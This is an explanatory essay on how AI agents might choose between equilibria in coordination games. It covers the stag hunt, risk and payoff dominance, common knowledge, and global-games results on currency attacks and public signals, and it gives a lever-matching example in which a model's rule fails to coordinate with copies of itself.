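# Common knowledge and equilibrium selection in coordination among AI agents

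## Coordination games, common knowledge and the problem of several equilibria

AI agents from different developers sometimes have to choose the same option without a shared controller to pick it for them. For example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent may both support two data formats, but an order goes through only if they use the same one. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each player's best action depends on matching the others, so there are several outcomes in which no player wants to change their own choice. Equilibrium selection is the problem of predicting which of these outcomes will occur. Theorists disagree about how it depends on common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. On one influential view, a single outcome becomes predictable only when the players lack common knowledge of the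 payoffs.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that developers increasingly deploy large language models (LLMs) in settings where they must coordinate without communicating. This is easy to get wrong, as a game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) shows. Two players each have five numbered levers and are rewarded for pulling the same one, but the numbering differs from player to player. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, reasoned correctly that if each player moves to the lever the other has just pulled, they will swap places forever, so exactly one of them has to move. It decided to start on lever 1, then move to the other player's lever if that lever had a higher number by its own numbering, and otherwise stay. Two copies of the model using this rule never match unless their first pulls do. Each starts on its own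 lever 1 and sees the other on a higher number, so both move and swap places. Each then sees the other on lever 1, so both stay where they are.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that, overall, frontier agents coordinate well with copies of their own model and poorly with other models.

### The stag hunt

The usual example of a coordination game goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The philosopher David Lewis retells it in *Convention* (1969). Hungry people in a wilderness can catch rabbits separately and eat badly, or hunt a stag together and eat well. If even one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag gets away. The table below shows a version with two hunters, and hares instead of rabbits. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

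| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

For software agents, the stag might be a faster protocol that works only if both adopt it, and the hare might be an old protocol that each can run alone.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The stag hunt has two. If both players hunt stag, each gets 4, and a player who switches alone drops to 3. If both hunt hare, each gets 3, and a player who switches alone drops to 0. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter could get 3 instead of 0 by switching, and the hare hunter could get 4 instead of 3. Lewis counts the hare outcome as an equilibrium, though a poor one, because catching a rabbit is still better than hunting stag alone. People who always split up to catch rabbits are following a convention just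 as much as people who always hunt together.

How sure of the other player does a stag hunter need to be? Let *p* be the probability that one player assigns to the other hunting stag. Stag then pays 4*p* on average and hare pays 3 regardless, so stag is worth choosing only if 4*p* ≥ 3, that is, if *p* is at least 3/4. (At exactly 3/4 a player is indifferent. This gives the game a third equilibrium, in which both randomise and hunt stag three times in four, but the slightest change in either player's belief upsets it.)

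The game theorist Eric van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, derives the same threshold from what a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. The loss is 1 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare, so the threshold is 3/(1 + 3), and it changes with the payoffs. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) ask whether a reader would take a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. The bet breaks even if the stranger has a 90% chance of accepting, and van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

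The required confidence also rises with the number of players. Suppose ten hunters face the payoffs above, the stag escapes unless all ten take part, and each hunter expects the others to decide independently. Each must then think every other hunter is about 97% likely to take part for hunting stag to be worthwhile. In Lewis's extreme example, a millionaire promises to share out a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them first sends $10, and Lewis says he would keep his money.

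### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An obvious way to choose between the equilibria is to take the one everybody prefers, called the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the running example, this is stag, which gives each player 4 instead of 3.

The other main criterion is how safe each action is for a player who has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does best against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3, so hare is risk-dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. For two-by-two games, they multiplied the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, and defined the equilibrium with the larger product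 as risk-dominant. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag. In symmetric games, this method gives the same result as the fifty-fifty test.

The criteria conflict only because the payoff for hare is so high. Van Damme and Carlsson set the payoff of a successful joint hunt to 1 and the safe payoff to *x*, and find that the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant whenever *x* exceeds 1/2, as it does in the running example, where *x* = 3/4. If a hare were worth 1.9 instead of 3, both criteria would favor stag.

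Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict, because they thought rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality. Harsanyi later came to favour risk dominance. A common defence of choosing stag is that the players know they would persuade each other to choose it if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson think this comes close to assuming collective rationality, when the argument should derive the choice from each individual's reasons. Their criticism seems right, but it isn't evidence that players will choose hare.

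### Why rationality alone does not choose

Van Damme gives the standard argument for Nash equilibrium. Suppose that a correct theory of rational play exists, that it recommends one strategy to each player, and that the players know the theory. The recommended strategies must then form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise a player who knew the theory would do better by ignoring its recommendation. John Nash's own version starts from the principle that a rational prediction should be unique. But in the stag hunt, "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are both Nash equilibria, so the argument does not determine which one the theory should recommend.

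Theorists have proposed many stricter versions of Nash equilibrium to rule out implausible equilibria. Each equilibrium of the stag hunt is strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. None of the established versions rules out strict equilibria, so they don't help to choose between the equilibria of the stag hunt.

Thinking harder about the other player doesn't obviously help either. Ann should hunt stag only if she is at least 3/4 confident that Ben will, and Ben will only if he is at least that confident in Ann. So Ann has to form a view about Ben's confidence in her, which depends on his view of her confidence in him, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through this regress for a couple who have lost each other in a department store and must each pick a floor to search. Expecting stag at every level is consistent,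 but so is expecting hare at every level.

Common knowledge that both players will hunt stag would end the regress, but it assumes the choices that a theory of selection has to explain. Common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality is a weaker condition, and it rules out neither chain of reasoning. The dispute over equilibrium selection mostly concerns common knowledge of the payoffs.

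### What common knowledge is

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave the definition of common knowledge that game theorists use. Two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. They have it, for example, if both are present when the event happens and see each other there. Shared knowledge requires only that each person knows of the event, even if neither knows whether the other does.

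Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, retell a puzzle in which the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge changes what people do. In the version with two children, Ann and Ben both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second. Without the announcement, they would keep saying no forever.

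Before the father speaks, Ann knows that somebody is muddy, because she can see Ben. But her own forehead might be clean, and then Ben would see no mud and wouldn't know that anyone was muddy. So Ann doesn't know that Ben knows. Once the father announces that somebody is muddy, she does. If Ann were clean, Ben would conclude that he was muddy and say yes to the first question. He says no, so Ann learns that she is muddy. Ben reasons the same way about her.

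Aumann formally defines common knowledge in terms of possible states of the world. In the true state, both children are muddy. Ann cannot rule out the state in which only Ben is muddy, and in that state Ben could not rule out the one in which neither is. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true one by any number of such steps, each leading from a state to one that somebody in it could not rule out. "Somebody is muddy" is false in the state in which neither child is, so it is not common knowledge until the father's announcement rules out that state.

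Let $Ep$ mean "everyone knows $p$", $E^2p$ mean "everyone knows that everyone knows $p$", and so on. Common knowledge of $p$ requires $E^kp$ for every $k$. Fagin and colleagues point out that, with $m$ muddy children, the children have $E^{m-1}p$ but not $E^mp$ before the father speaks, and that $E^mp$ would be enough to solve the puzzle. Some tasks therefore require only a finite number of these levels.

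Lewis had got to the idea earlier, by a different route. In Lewis's account, a fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs (a notice on the wall, for example) meets these conditions:

- Everyone has reason to believe that the notice is there.
- The notice gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it is there.
- The notice gives everyone reason to believe the fact.

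The endless chain then follows if the members of the group also have reason to believe that they share background information and standards of inference. The chain consists of reasons to believe, which nobody has to think through one by one, and this answers the objection that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many thoughts about thoughts. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, recalls that Lewis came to regret the name "common knowledge" because the definition does not guarantee that the belief is true.

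LLM agents have both public and private information. *DICE*, a 2026 paper on coordination among LLM agents, models a shared chat or a judge's feedback as a public stream that becomes common knowledge, while scratchpads and retrieved documents stay private. If two agents each retrieve the stag hunt's payoff table into their own context, both know the payoffs, but neither necessarily knows that the other does. If the table is posted in the shared chat, each also knows that the other knows the payoffs, at least if each can count on the other to read the chat.

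### The question and the rival answers

If two agents have common knowledge of the stag hunt's payoffs and of each other's rationality, does theory allow both equilibria, so that predicting a single one requires some gap in that common knowledge? What happens to the prediction if the agents can talk first, follow the same specification, or make commitments the other can verify?

Several answers compete:

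- Carlsson and van Damme argue that a single outcome follows once each player sees the payoffs only through a slightly noisy private signal (a "global game"), and in two-player stag hunts it is the risk-dominant one.
- Sceptics reply that missing common knowledge does not settle the matter by itself, and van Damme and Carlsson themselves show that different forms of payoff uncertainty can give very different results.
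- Others derive one outcome with common knowledge of the payoffs intact, for example from the order of moves or from a learning process with occasional mistakes.
- In the tradition of Lewis and the economist Thomas Schelling, precedent and focal points (equilibria that players expect each other to pick because they stand out) do the selecting, and a shared specification might do the same for AI agents.
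- A further group of proposals lets the agents exchange messages, make verifiable commitments or submit programs that can read each other before acting.

AI agents complicate all of these answers because two agents may be copies of one model, as in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which has identical models play a single round with no history and no way to communicate. An agent that is certain its counterpart will make the same choice can ignore the mismatched cells of the table and compare only 4 with 3. Whether a rational agent may reason this way is contested. Copies with different prompts or private documents may also choose differently, and in the lever game being alike was the problem.

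Agents may also follow published rules. Such a rule could serve as Lewis's notice on the wall if each agent has reason to believe that the other follows it and reads it the same way. Copies of one model plausibly meet Lewis's requirement of shared standards of inference more easily than agents from different developers do. How much of the chain agents can build also depends on how reliably their messages arrive.

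Finally, agents may be able to inspect each other's code, which human players cannot do. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) shows why this could matter. Two agents start with the values 0 and 1, and it is common knowledge which agent holds which value. They must agree on one of the values, which requires the choice itself to become common knowledge. The paper proves that the value the choosing agent picks cannot become common knowledge unless that agent's strategy already is.

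## The case that one predicted outcome requires missing common knowledge

The global games argument rests on a theorem from Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a two-player, two-action game, players who see the payoffs through noisy private signals have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks towards zero.

In *Global Games*, the economists Morris and Shin (2000) use this result to argue that many economic models have several equilibria because of two assumptions that theorists make for convenience: that the fundamental (the state of the world that sets the payoffs, written θ) is common knowledge, and that players in equilibrium are certain what the others will do. Together, these assumptions let players coordinate their beliefs and actions perfectly on any of the equilibria. If Morris and Shin are right, the stag hunt has two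 equilibria because the textbook version assumes the hunters know more than real hunters would.

### An investment game with two equilibria

Morris and Shin's main example comes from Carlsson and van Damme. Two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0.

| | Other invests | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
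| Stay out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose θ is common knowledge. If θ is above 1, investing is better than staying out whatever the other player does, so investing is dominant. If θ is below 0, staying out is dominant. Between 0 and 1 there are two equilibria. If both players invest, each gets θ, which is positive, and a player who switched to staying out would get 0. If both stay out, each gets 0, and a player who switched to investing would get θ − 1, which is negative.

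The stag hunt in the running example is this game with θ = 1/4. Subtracting 3 from each payoff and dividing by 4 makes the payoff 0 for a hare, 1/4 for a shared stag and −3/4 for a failed stag hunt. Neither step changes which action is better against a given belief. If a hare is worth *h* instead of 3, then θ is 1 − *h*/4, so θ falls as hares become more valuable.

Now suppose that neither player sees θ directly. Player *i* sees a private signal

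$$x_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before the signals arrive, the players regard every value of θ as equally likely (a "flat prior"). Two software agents deciding whether to adopt a faster protocol would be in roughly this position if each estimated the benefit from its own test runs.

A player who sees the signal *x* expects θ to be *x* on average. The other player's signal differs from *x* by two independent errors, so the player believes that signal is normally distributed around *x* with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\sigma$. A strategy is now a rule that gives an action for every possible signal. The simplest kind is a threshold strategy, in which the player invests when the signal is above some fixed value and stays out otherwise.

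### Deleting dominated strategies from both ends

The argument begins with extreme signals. A player whose signal is below 0 stays out, because they expect to lose by investing even if the other player is certain to invest. A player whose signal is above 1 invests, because they expect to gain by doing so even if the other player is certain to stay out. These two ranges are called dominance regions, and in them a player can decide without predicting what the other will do.

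Next, suppose that each player knows the other is rational. Take a player whose signal is 0.05, with σ = 0.1. The other player stays out at every signal below 0. Even if the other invests at every signal above 0, there is a 36% chance that the other's signal is below 0. The expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, and the player stays out. The same calculation rules out investing at every signal below 0.148. Similarly, a player with a signal above 0.852 invests even if the other stays out at every signal below 1.

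If each player knows that the other has reasoned this far, both can repeat the step with 0.148 in place of 0 and 0.852 in place of 1. In general, if the other player is sure to stay out below some value *k*, then a rational player stays out below *b*(*k*), which is the value of *x* that solves

$$x = \Phi\left(\frac{k - x}{\sqrt{2}\sigma}\right).$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the right-hand side is the probability that the other's signal is below *k*. With σ = 0.1, the rounds go as follows.

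| Round | Stays out below | Invests above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 11 | 0.478 | 0.522 |

The lower bound keeps rising and the upper bound keeps falling. They can settle only at a value where *b*(*k*) = *k*, and putting *x* = *k* into the equation gives *k* = Φ(0) = 1/2. Both bounds therefore converge to 1/2. Only one strategy survives: invest if the signal is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below. (At exactly 1/2 the player is indifferent.)

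Each round adds a layer of knowledge about rationality. In round 2 each player knows that the other is rational, in round 3 each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Each player also needs to know how the noise works, and to know that the other knows it. So the argument assumes common knowledge of nearly everything except the payoffs.

### Why the threshold is 1/2 however small the noise

The number 1/2 comes from what a player believes on seeing a signal at the threshold. Suppose both players switch at *k*, and one sees exactly *k*. With a flat prior, that player can't infer from the signal whether its own error was high or low, so the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below *k*. The other player then invests with probability 1/2, and the expected payoff from investing is *k* − 1/2. A player at the threshold must be indifferent between the actions, so *k* is 1/2.

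This is the same fifty-fifty test that defines risk dominance in a symmetric game. Investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2, and staying out is risk-dominant below that. In the stag hunt θ is 1/4, so two hunters with precise signals both hunt hare.

This reasoning holds for any standard deviation σ above zero. The size of σ does affect how often a stray signal leads to the wrong action. When θ = 1/4, each player invests with a probability of about 0.6% if σ = 0.1, and practically never if σ = 0.01. It also affects how many rounds of reasoning the players need. With σ = 0.01, the second round rules out investing only for signals below 0.027, and it takes more than eighty rounds to get as close to 1/2 as the table gets in eleven. With no noise, the process stops after the first round and both equilibria remain.

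A tiny error can matter a lot even when each player is almost certain of the payoffs. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, explain why by counting levels of knowledge. Suppose the errors are never larger than 0.02 and both players see 0.25. Each then knows that θ is at least 0.23. Each also knows that the other's signal is at least 0.21, so the other must know that θ is at least 0.19. Every further level lowers the bound by another 0.04. The bound is 0.03 at the sixth level and −0.01 at the seventh, so the players do not have seventh-level knowledge that θ is at least 0. With smaller errors, this knowledge still fails, but at a higher level, so it is never common knowledge that θ lies outside the region where staying out is dominant.

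Van Damme and Carlsson tell the same story about hunters who each estimate how many hares are in the forest by looking around. A hunter who sees slightly too few hares to give up on the stag still worries that another hunter has seen more. A hunter who sees even fewer worries that another hunter has this worry, and so on down to quite low numbers of hares. Van Damme and Carlsson attribute the result to the lack of common knowledge, and note a loosely similar effect in Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, in which messages between the players can get lost.

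The selected outcome is often bad for both players. Both prefer investing together to staying out whenever θ is above 0, but they stay out when θ is between 0 and 1/2. Morris and Shin emphasize this inefficiency, and in their view the theory explains how people end up in a bank run or financial crisis that all of them would rather avoid.

### More than two players

The threshold stays at 1/2 if a large population of investors plays the game and investing pays θ − 1 + *l*, where *l* is the share of the others who invest. With *n* players whose errors are independent and come from the same distribution, each player's error is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on. A player at the threshold therefore assigns probability 1/*n* to each number of others who could have higher signals. In a very large population, *l* is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.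 Its average is 1/2, so investing again pays θ − 1/2 on average.

Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. Players can use it as a shortcut. They estimate θ from the signal, suppose that the share of others investing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and choose the best action given those assumptions. The belief is wrong away from the threshold. For example, when a player's signal is 0.9 and the noise is small, nearly everyone else invests. But the shortcut still leads to the right action, and players don't have to work out how others are reasoning.

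With more than two players, the argument does not always select the risk-dominant equilibrium, at least as Harsanyi and Selten defined it. Take a stag hunt that fails unless all *n* hunters join in. Van Damme and Carlsson show that, whatever the size of the noise, each hunter goes for the stag only if a hare is worth less than 1/*n* of a share in the stag. For ten hunters, that cutoff is 0.1. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, in which players form expectations from independent starting beliefs, gives a cutoff of about 0.18. A proposal by Werner Güth, based on the product of the players' losses from deviating, gives 1/2 for any number of hunters. The three rules agree only when there are two players.

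### Currency attacks

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper applied the argument to speculation against a currency. A government pegs its exchange rate at *e*\*. Without the peg, the currency would float at *f*(θ), where θ is the strength of the economy and *f* increases with θ. Each of many speculators chooses whether to attack by selling one unit of the currency short, at a cost *t*. If the government gives up the peg, an attacker earns *e*\* − *f*(θ) − *t*. If it defends the peg, an attacker loses *t*. Defending costs the government more when more speculators attack, and less when θ is high. So at each θ, the government gives up the peg if the share of speculators who attack reaches a critical level, *a*(θ).

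Under common knowledge of θ, there are three ranges of fundamentals:

- When θ is low, the currency is unstable, because the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks.
- When θ is high, the currency is stable, because the fall in its value would be too small to cover an attacker's costs.
- In between, the currency is "ripe for attack". It collapses if speculators expect it to collapse and survives if they expect it to survive.

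Morris and Shin object that theorists could not use the middle range to explain the timing of real crises. By most accounts, the European Exchange Rate Mechanism was vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. The effect of a policy such as a tax on currency trades is also hard to predict when there are several equilibria, because nobody can tell which one would follow.

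Morris and Shin prove that when each speculator observes θ with a small private error, there is a single value θ\* at or below which the peg collapses and above which it survives. They first show that attacking becomes more attractive when more of the others attack. They then consider a speculator whose signal is exactly at the threshold *k* that everyone is using, and show that this speculator's expected profit from attacking falls steadily as *k* rises. The profit is positive when *k* is in the unstable range and negative when it is in the stable range, so it equals zero at exactly one *k*. Finally, they show that in any equilibrium, the lowest signal at which some speculators hold back and the highest at which some attack must both equal this *k*.

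When the noise is very small, θ\* solves

$$(1 - a(\theta^*))\,(e^* - f(\theta^*)) = t.$$

This follows from the Laplacian belief. A speculator at the threshold thinks any share of attackers equally likely, so the chance that the share exceeds *a*(θ\*) is 1 − *a*(θ\*). (The 1998 paper gave a simpler formula, which Morris and Shin withdrew after the economist Frank Heinemann found the mistake.)

For example, let the peg be 1, let *f*(θ) = θ, and let the critical share be θ − 0.2 when θ is above 0.2. If attacking costs 0.24, the currency is ripe for attack when θ is between 0.2 and 0.76. Under common knowledge, either outcome is possible anywhere in that range. With slightly noisy private signals, the peg collapses when θ is below 0.6 and survives when it is above. Raising the cost of an attack to 0.35 lowers this threshold to 0.5, so the model now makes a definite prediction about the effect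 of the tax on currency trades.

Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the uniqueness result beyond Morris and Shin's particular noise to a broader class of probability distributions, using the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. They found that it holds even when players can condition their choices on "sunspots", events that don't affect the payoffs.

Economists still use the argument to pick an equilibrium. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses it to build a statistical model of coups. A coup succeeds if the share of citizens who take part is at least as large as the regime's strength θ. Participants gain *b* if it succeeds and lose *k* if it fails. With very precise private signals, the Laplacian belief puts the chance of success at 1 − θ\* when the regime's strength is at the threshold θ\*, so the regime falls whenever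 θ is below *b*/(*b* + *k*). If *b* is three times *k*, every regime with θ below 3/4 falls. A model with two equilibria would not give a single prediction to compare with the data.

It is less clear whether people behave this way. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found only limited support for the selected equilibrium, and others in which a model of players who reason through only a few steps often fitted the behavior better. These results are unsurprising given the investment game, where people who stop after two or three rounds are left with a wide range of signals at which either action is reasonable. AI investors would need to be tested separately, because an agent might carry out more rounds or use the shortcut.

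### The general theorem

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved the most general of these results in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003). It covers any finite number of players and actions, provided the actions can be ordered from low to high and a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. As the noise in the signals vanishes, a single strategy for each player survives the deletion of dominated strategies.

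The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two actions and identical players. Suppose deletion from below stopped at a threshold of 0.4, and deletion from above at 0.6. A player with signal 0.4 would have to be indifferent when everyone else switches at 0.4, and a player with signal 0.6 when everyone else switches at 0.6. Both players have the same belief about how many others are above them, because under a flat prior a signal carries no information about its rank. But the player at 0.6 expects a higher θ, which makes the higher action more attractive, so they cannot both be indifferent and the two thresholds must coincide. If the prior is not flat, it is still almost flat over the tiny range of θ that a very precise signal leaves open, so the argument holds in the limit.

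Frankel and colleagues found that, in this general setting, which equilibrium survives may depend on fine details of the noise. Somebody who knows only that the signals are very precise therefore knows that there is one outcome, but not which one. According to a summary of the known cases reproduced in Oyama's *Global Games* (2024), the shape of the noise never matters in symmetric games with two actions, whatever the number of players, but it can matter with two players and four actions.

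A single noisy number may also be too simple a model of players' uncertainty. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, lets two players be unsure about every entry of the payoff table, as Carlsson and van Damme originally did, but gives them more than two actions. The predicted outcome can then fail to be unique because of a certain kind of cycle, in which the players take turns switching to a better action and end up where they started. Veiel gives an example with four actions per player where such a cycle exists even though higher actions reinforce each other.

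### The assumptions

The uniqueness results rest on three main conditions.

**Actions reinforce each other.** Investing must not become less attractive as more of the others invest. Every coordination game with two actions meets this condition, but a game with more actions meets it only if the actions can be ordered from low to high so that moving to a higher action never becomes less attractive when others move higher. The lever game that Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong has no such order. If the other player moves from lever 2 up to lever 3, lever 4 becomes less attractive compared with lever 3. The general theorem therefore does not apply to agents that only have to match on one of several equally good options.

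**Each action is dominant in some state.** If the players knew for certain that θ was between 0.1 and 0.9, the first round of deletion would rule out nothing. Always investing would be an equilibrium, since it pays θ in every state, and so would always staying out. But the states where an action is dominant can be far from the actual θ, and the players can think them very unlikely. Yildiz's *Global Games* states Carlsson and van Damme's theorem that, in two-player, two-action games, an action is selected if it is risk-dominant all along some continuous path from the actual game to one where it is dominant.

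**Private signals are precise relative to public ones.** A flat prior means the players share no information about θ in advance. If they do share some, the private signals have to be precise enough to outweigh it. In the investment game with normal noise, suppose public information alone leaves θ with a standard deviation of 0.1. Morris and Shin's condition then guarantees uniqueness only if the private errors have a standard deviation below about 0.034. With less precise private signals, public information can bring back several equilibria. Morris and Shin later looked for a deeper condition. Their *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007) gives two sufficient conditions for uniqueness in terms of the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, without reference to the precision of the signals.

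### Sufficient but not necessary

Missing common knowledge of the payoffs does not by itself guarantee one predicted outcome, as an example from Van Damme and Carlsson shows. Suppose that in the two-player stag hunt each hunter has a 1% chance, independently of the other, of finding an exceptional hare worth more than a share of the stag. Hunters know their own luck but not each other's, so the payoffs are not common knowledge. But a hunter who finds no exceptional hare can be 99% sure that the other hasn't found one either, which is well above the 75% that hunting stag requires. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hunt stag unless they find an exceptional hare, and another for both always to hunt hare.

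The global game adds correlation between the players' signals. Both signals are about the same θ, so a player whose signal is near a dominance region thinks that the other player's signal is probably near it too. This is how the dominance regions influence signals far away from them. Carlsson, van Damme, Morris, Shin and the others have proved that this kind of missing common knowledge, together with the assumptions above, is sufficient for a single outcome.

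It has not been proved that a single predicted outcome requires missing common knowledge. Something other than rationality could still select an equilibrium while the payoffs remain common knowledge. One candidate is the Laplacian shortcut, in which an agent treats every possible share of the others choosing a given action as equally likely. Such an agent will choose the risk-dominant action in the stag hunt even if it knows θ exactly and knows that everybody else does. If agents really decide that way, their uniform belief about each other selects the equilibrium, with or without noise in the payoffs.

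## The case that missing common knowledge does not settle the outcome

Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, sum up the appeal of global games: a little uncertainty about fundamentals breaks the circular logic of self-fulfilling expectations and leaves one equilibrium. Critics accept the theorems behind this claim but object that players can lack common knowledge of the payoffs in many ways. In some, the game keeps several equilibria, and in others it has only one, but which one depends on details of the players' beliefs that nobody could observe.

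### Precise public signals

In the investment game of the last section, players had no shared information about θ. Morris and Shin add some. Everyone sees a public signal *y*, which leaves θ normally distributed around *y* with standard deviation τ. Each player also sees a private signal *x* with standard deviation σ, as before. The best estimate of θ is then a weighted average of the two signals,

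$$\bar\theta = \frac{\sigma^2 y + \tau^2 x}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2},$$

and a threshold strategy is to invest when this estimate is above some value κ.

A player at the threshold no longer thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it. Suppose κ is higher than *y*. A player whose estimate is κ must have seen a private signal well above *y*. Some of that is probably luck, so the other player has probably seen something lower. The probability that the other stays out is $\Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}(\kappa - y))$, and the player is indifferent when this equals κ:

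$$\kappa = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\gamma}\,(\kappa - y)\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}.$$

The right-hand side is an S-shaped function of κ with a maximum slope of $\sqrt{\gamma/2\pi}$. If γ is at most 2π (about 6.3), the right-hand side is never steeper than the left-hand side, so the equation has only one solution. If γ is larger, the equation has several solutions for some values of *y*.

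Take the stag hunt, where θ is 1/4, and suppose the public signal is also 1/4 and σ is 0.1.

| Public noise τ | γ | Equilibrium thresholds κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 1,333 | almost 0, 0.23, almost 1 |

The game has one equilibrium with the vaguer public signal. With the sharper one, it has the two equilibria of the textbook game, even though neither hunter knows θ exactly. Both hunters can go for the stag at almost any positive estimate of θ, or stick to hares at almost any estimate below 1. Restoring a single equilibrium would require σ to fall below about 0.009. When τ is small, the equilibrium is unique if roughly σ ≤ 3.5τ², so if the public noise is halved, the private noise must be cut to a quarter to keep it unique.

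The public signal matters even when the equilibrium is unique. In the first row of the table, the threshold is 0.88, whereas risk dominance would give 1/2. Morris and Shin show that this effect can persist as all the noise vanishes. If σ shrinks in proportion to τ², players eventually ignore *y* when they estimate θ, but they still use it to predict each other. For example, if σ = 2τ² and *y* = 1/3, the threshold approaches about 0.70. The risk-dominant outcome therefore follows only if the noise in private signals, σ, shrinks much faster than τ².

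Morris and Shin cite evidence from advertising that public information has this outsized effect. The economist Michael Chwe found that ads during the Super Bowl, the American football final, cost more per viewer than other ads. The companies that pay this premium tend to sell things whose value depends on other people buying them too, such as computers and beer, while battery makers don't pay it.

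The usual reply is that the uniqueness result does not cover precise public signals. According to Lukyanov and Makhmudova's *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), Christian Hellwig showed in 2002 that the equilibrium is unique when shared prior information is vague enough relative to the private signals. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) reports that a more precise public signal can sometimes ensure uniqueness rather than restore multiple equilibria. In the investment game, there is only one equilibrium if the public signal *y* is below 0 or above 1, however precise it is.

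### Public information that comes from play

The reply depends on private signals improving while public information stays the same. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, argue that this is unlikely in a real crisis, when people watch prices and each other closely.

In their model, a regime (a currency peg, for example) falls if the share of people attacking it exceeds its strength θ. With a public signal from outside, the condition for uniqueness resembles Morris and Shin's: σ must be at most √(2π)τ², or about 2.5τ². Angeletos and Werning then let people trade an asset that pays θ before they decide whether to attack. Everyone sees its price *p*. A trader with private signal *x* and risk aversion ρ buys (*x* − *p*)/(ρσ²) units, so people with more precise signals trade more aggressively. Total demand is (θ − *p*)/(ρσ²), and it must equal the supply, which is random with mean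 0 and standard deviation *s*. The price is therefore a public signal of θ with noise

$$\tau = \rho s \sigma^2.$$

Halving the private noise cuts the public noise to a quarter. Putting this τ into the condition for uniqueness gives

$$\sigma^3 \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\rho^2 s^2}.$$

If ρ and *s* are both 1, the equilibrium is unique only if σ is at least 0.74. So precise private signals now lead to several equilibria, although they lead to a unique one with a fixed public signal.

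Andrew Atkeson had pointed out earlier that a price that reveals θ perfectly could restore common knowledge. Angeletos and Werning prevent this by keeping the asset's supply random. Players in their model never have common knowledge of θ, but several equilibria still exist. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the idea that missing common knowledge is enough to settle the outcome, because the model uses the same kind of private signals as the original theorem.

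The same thing happens without a financial market if everyone sees a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking, as people might in a bank run or a riot. A public count of how many software agents had already adopted a new protocol would have the same effect. Private observations of others' actions can also have this effect. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019) let each player observe the others' actions privately, and find several equilibria when these observations are precise and one when they are imprecise.

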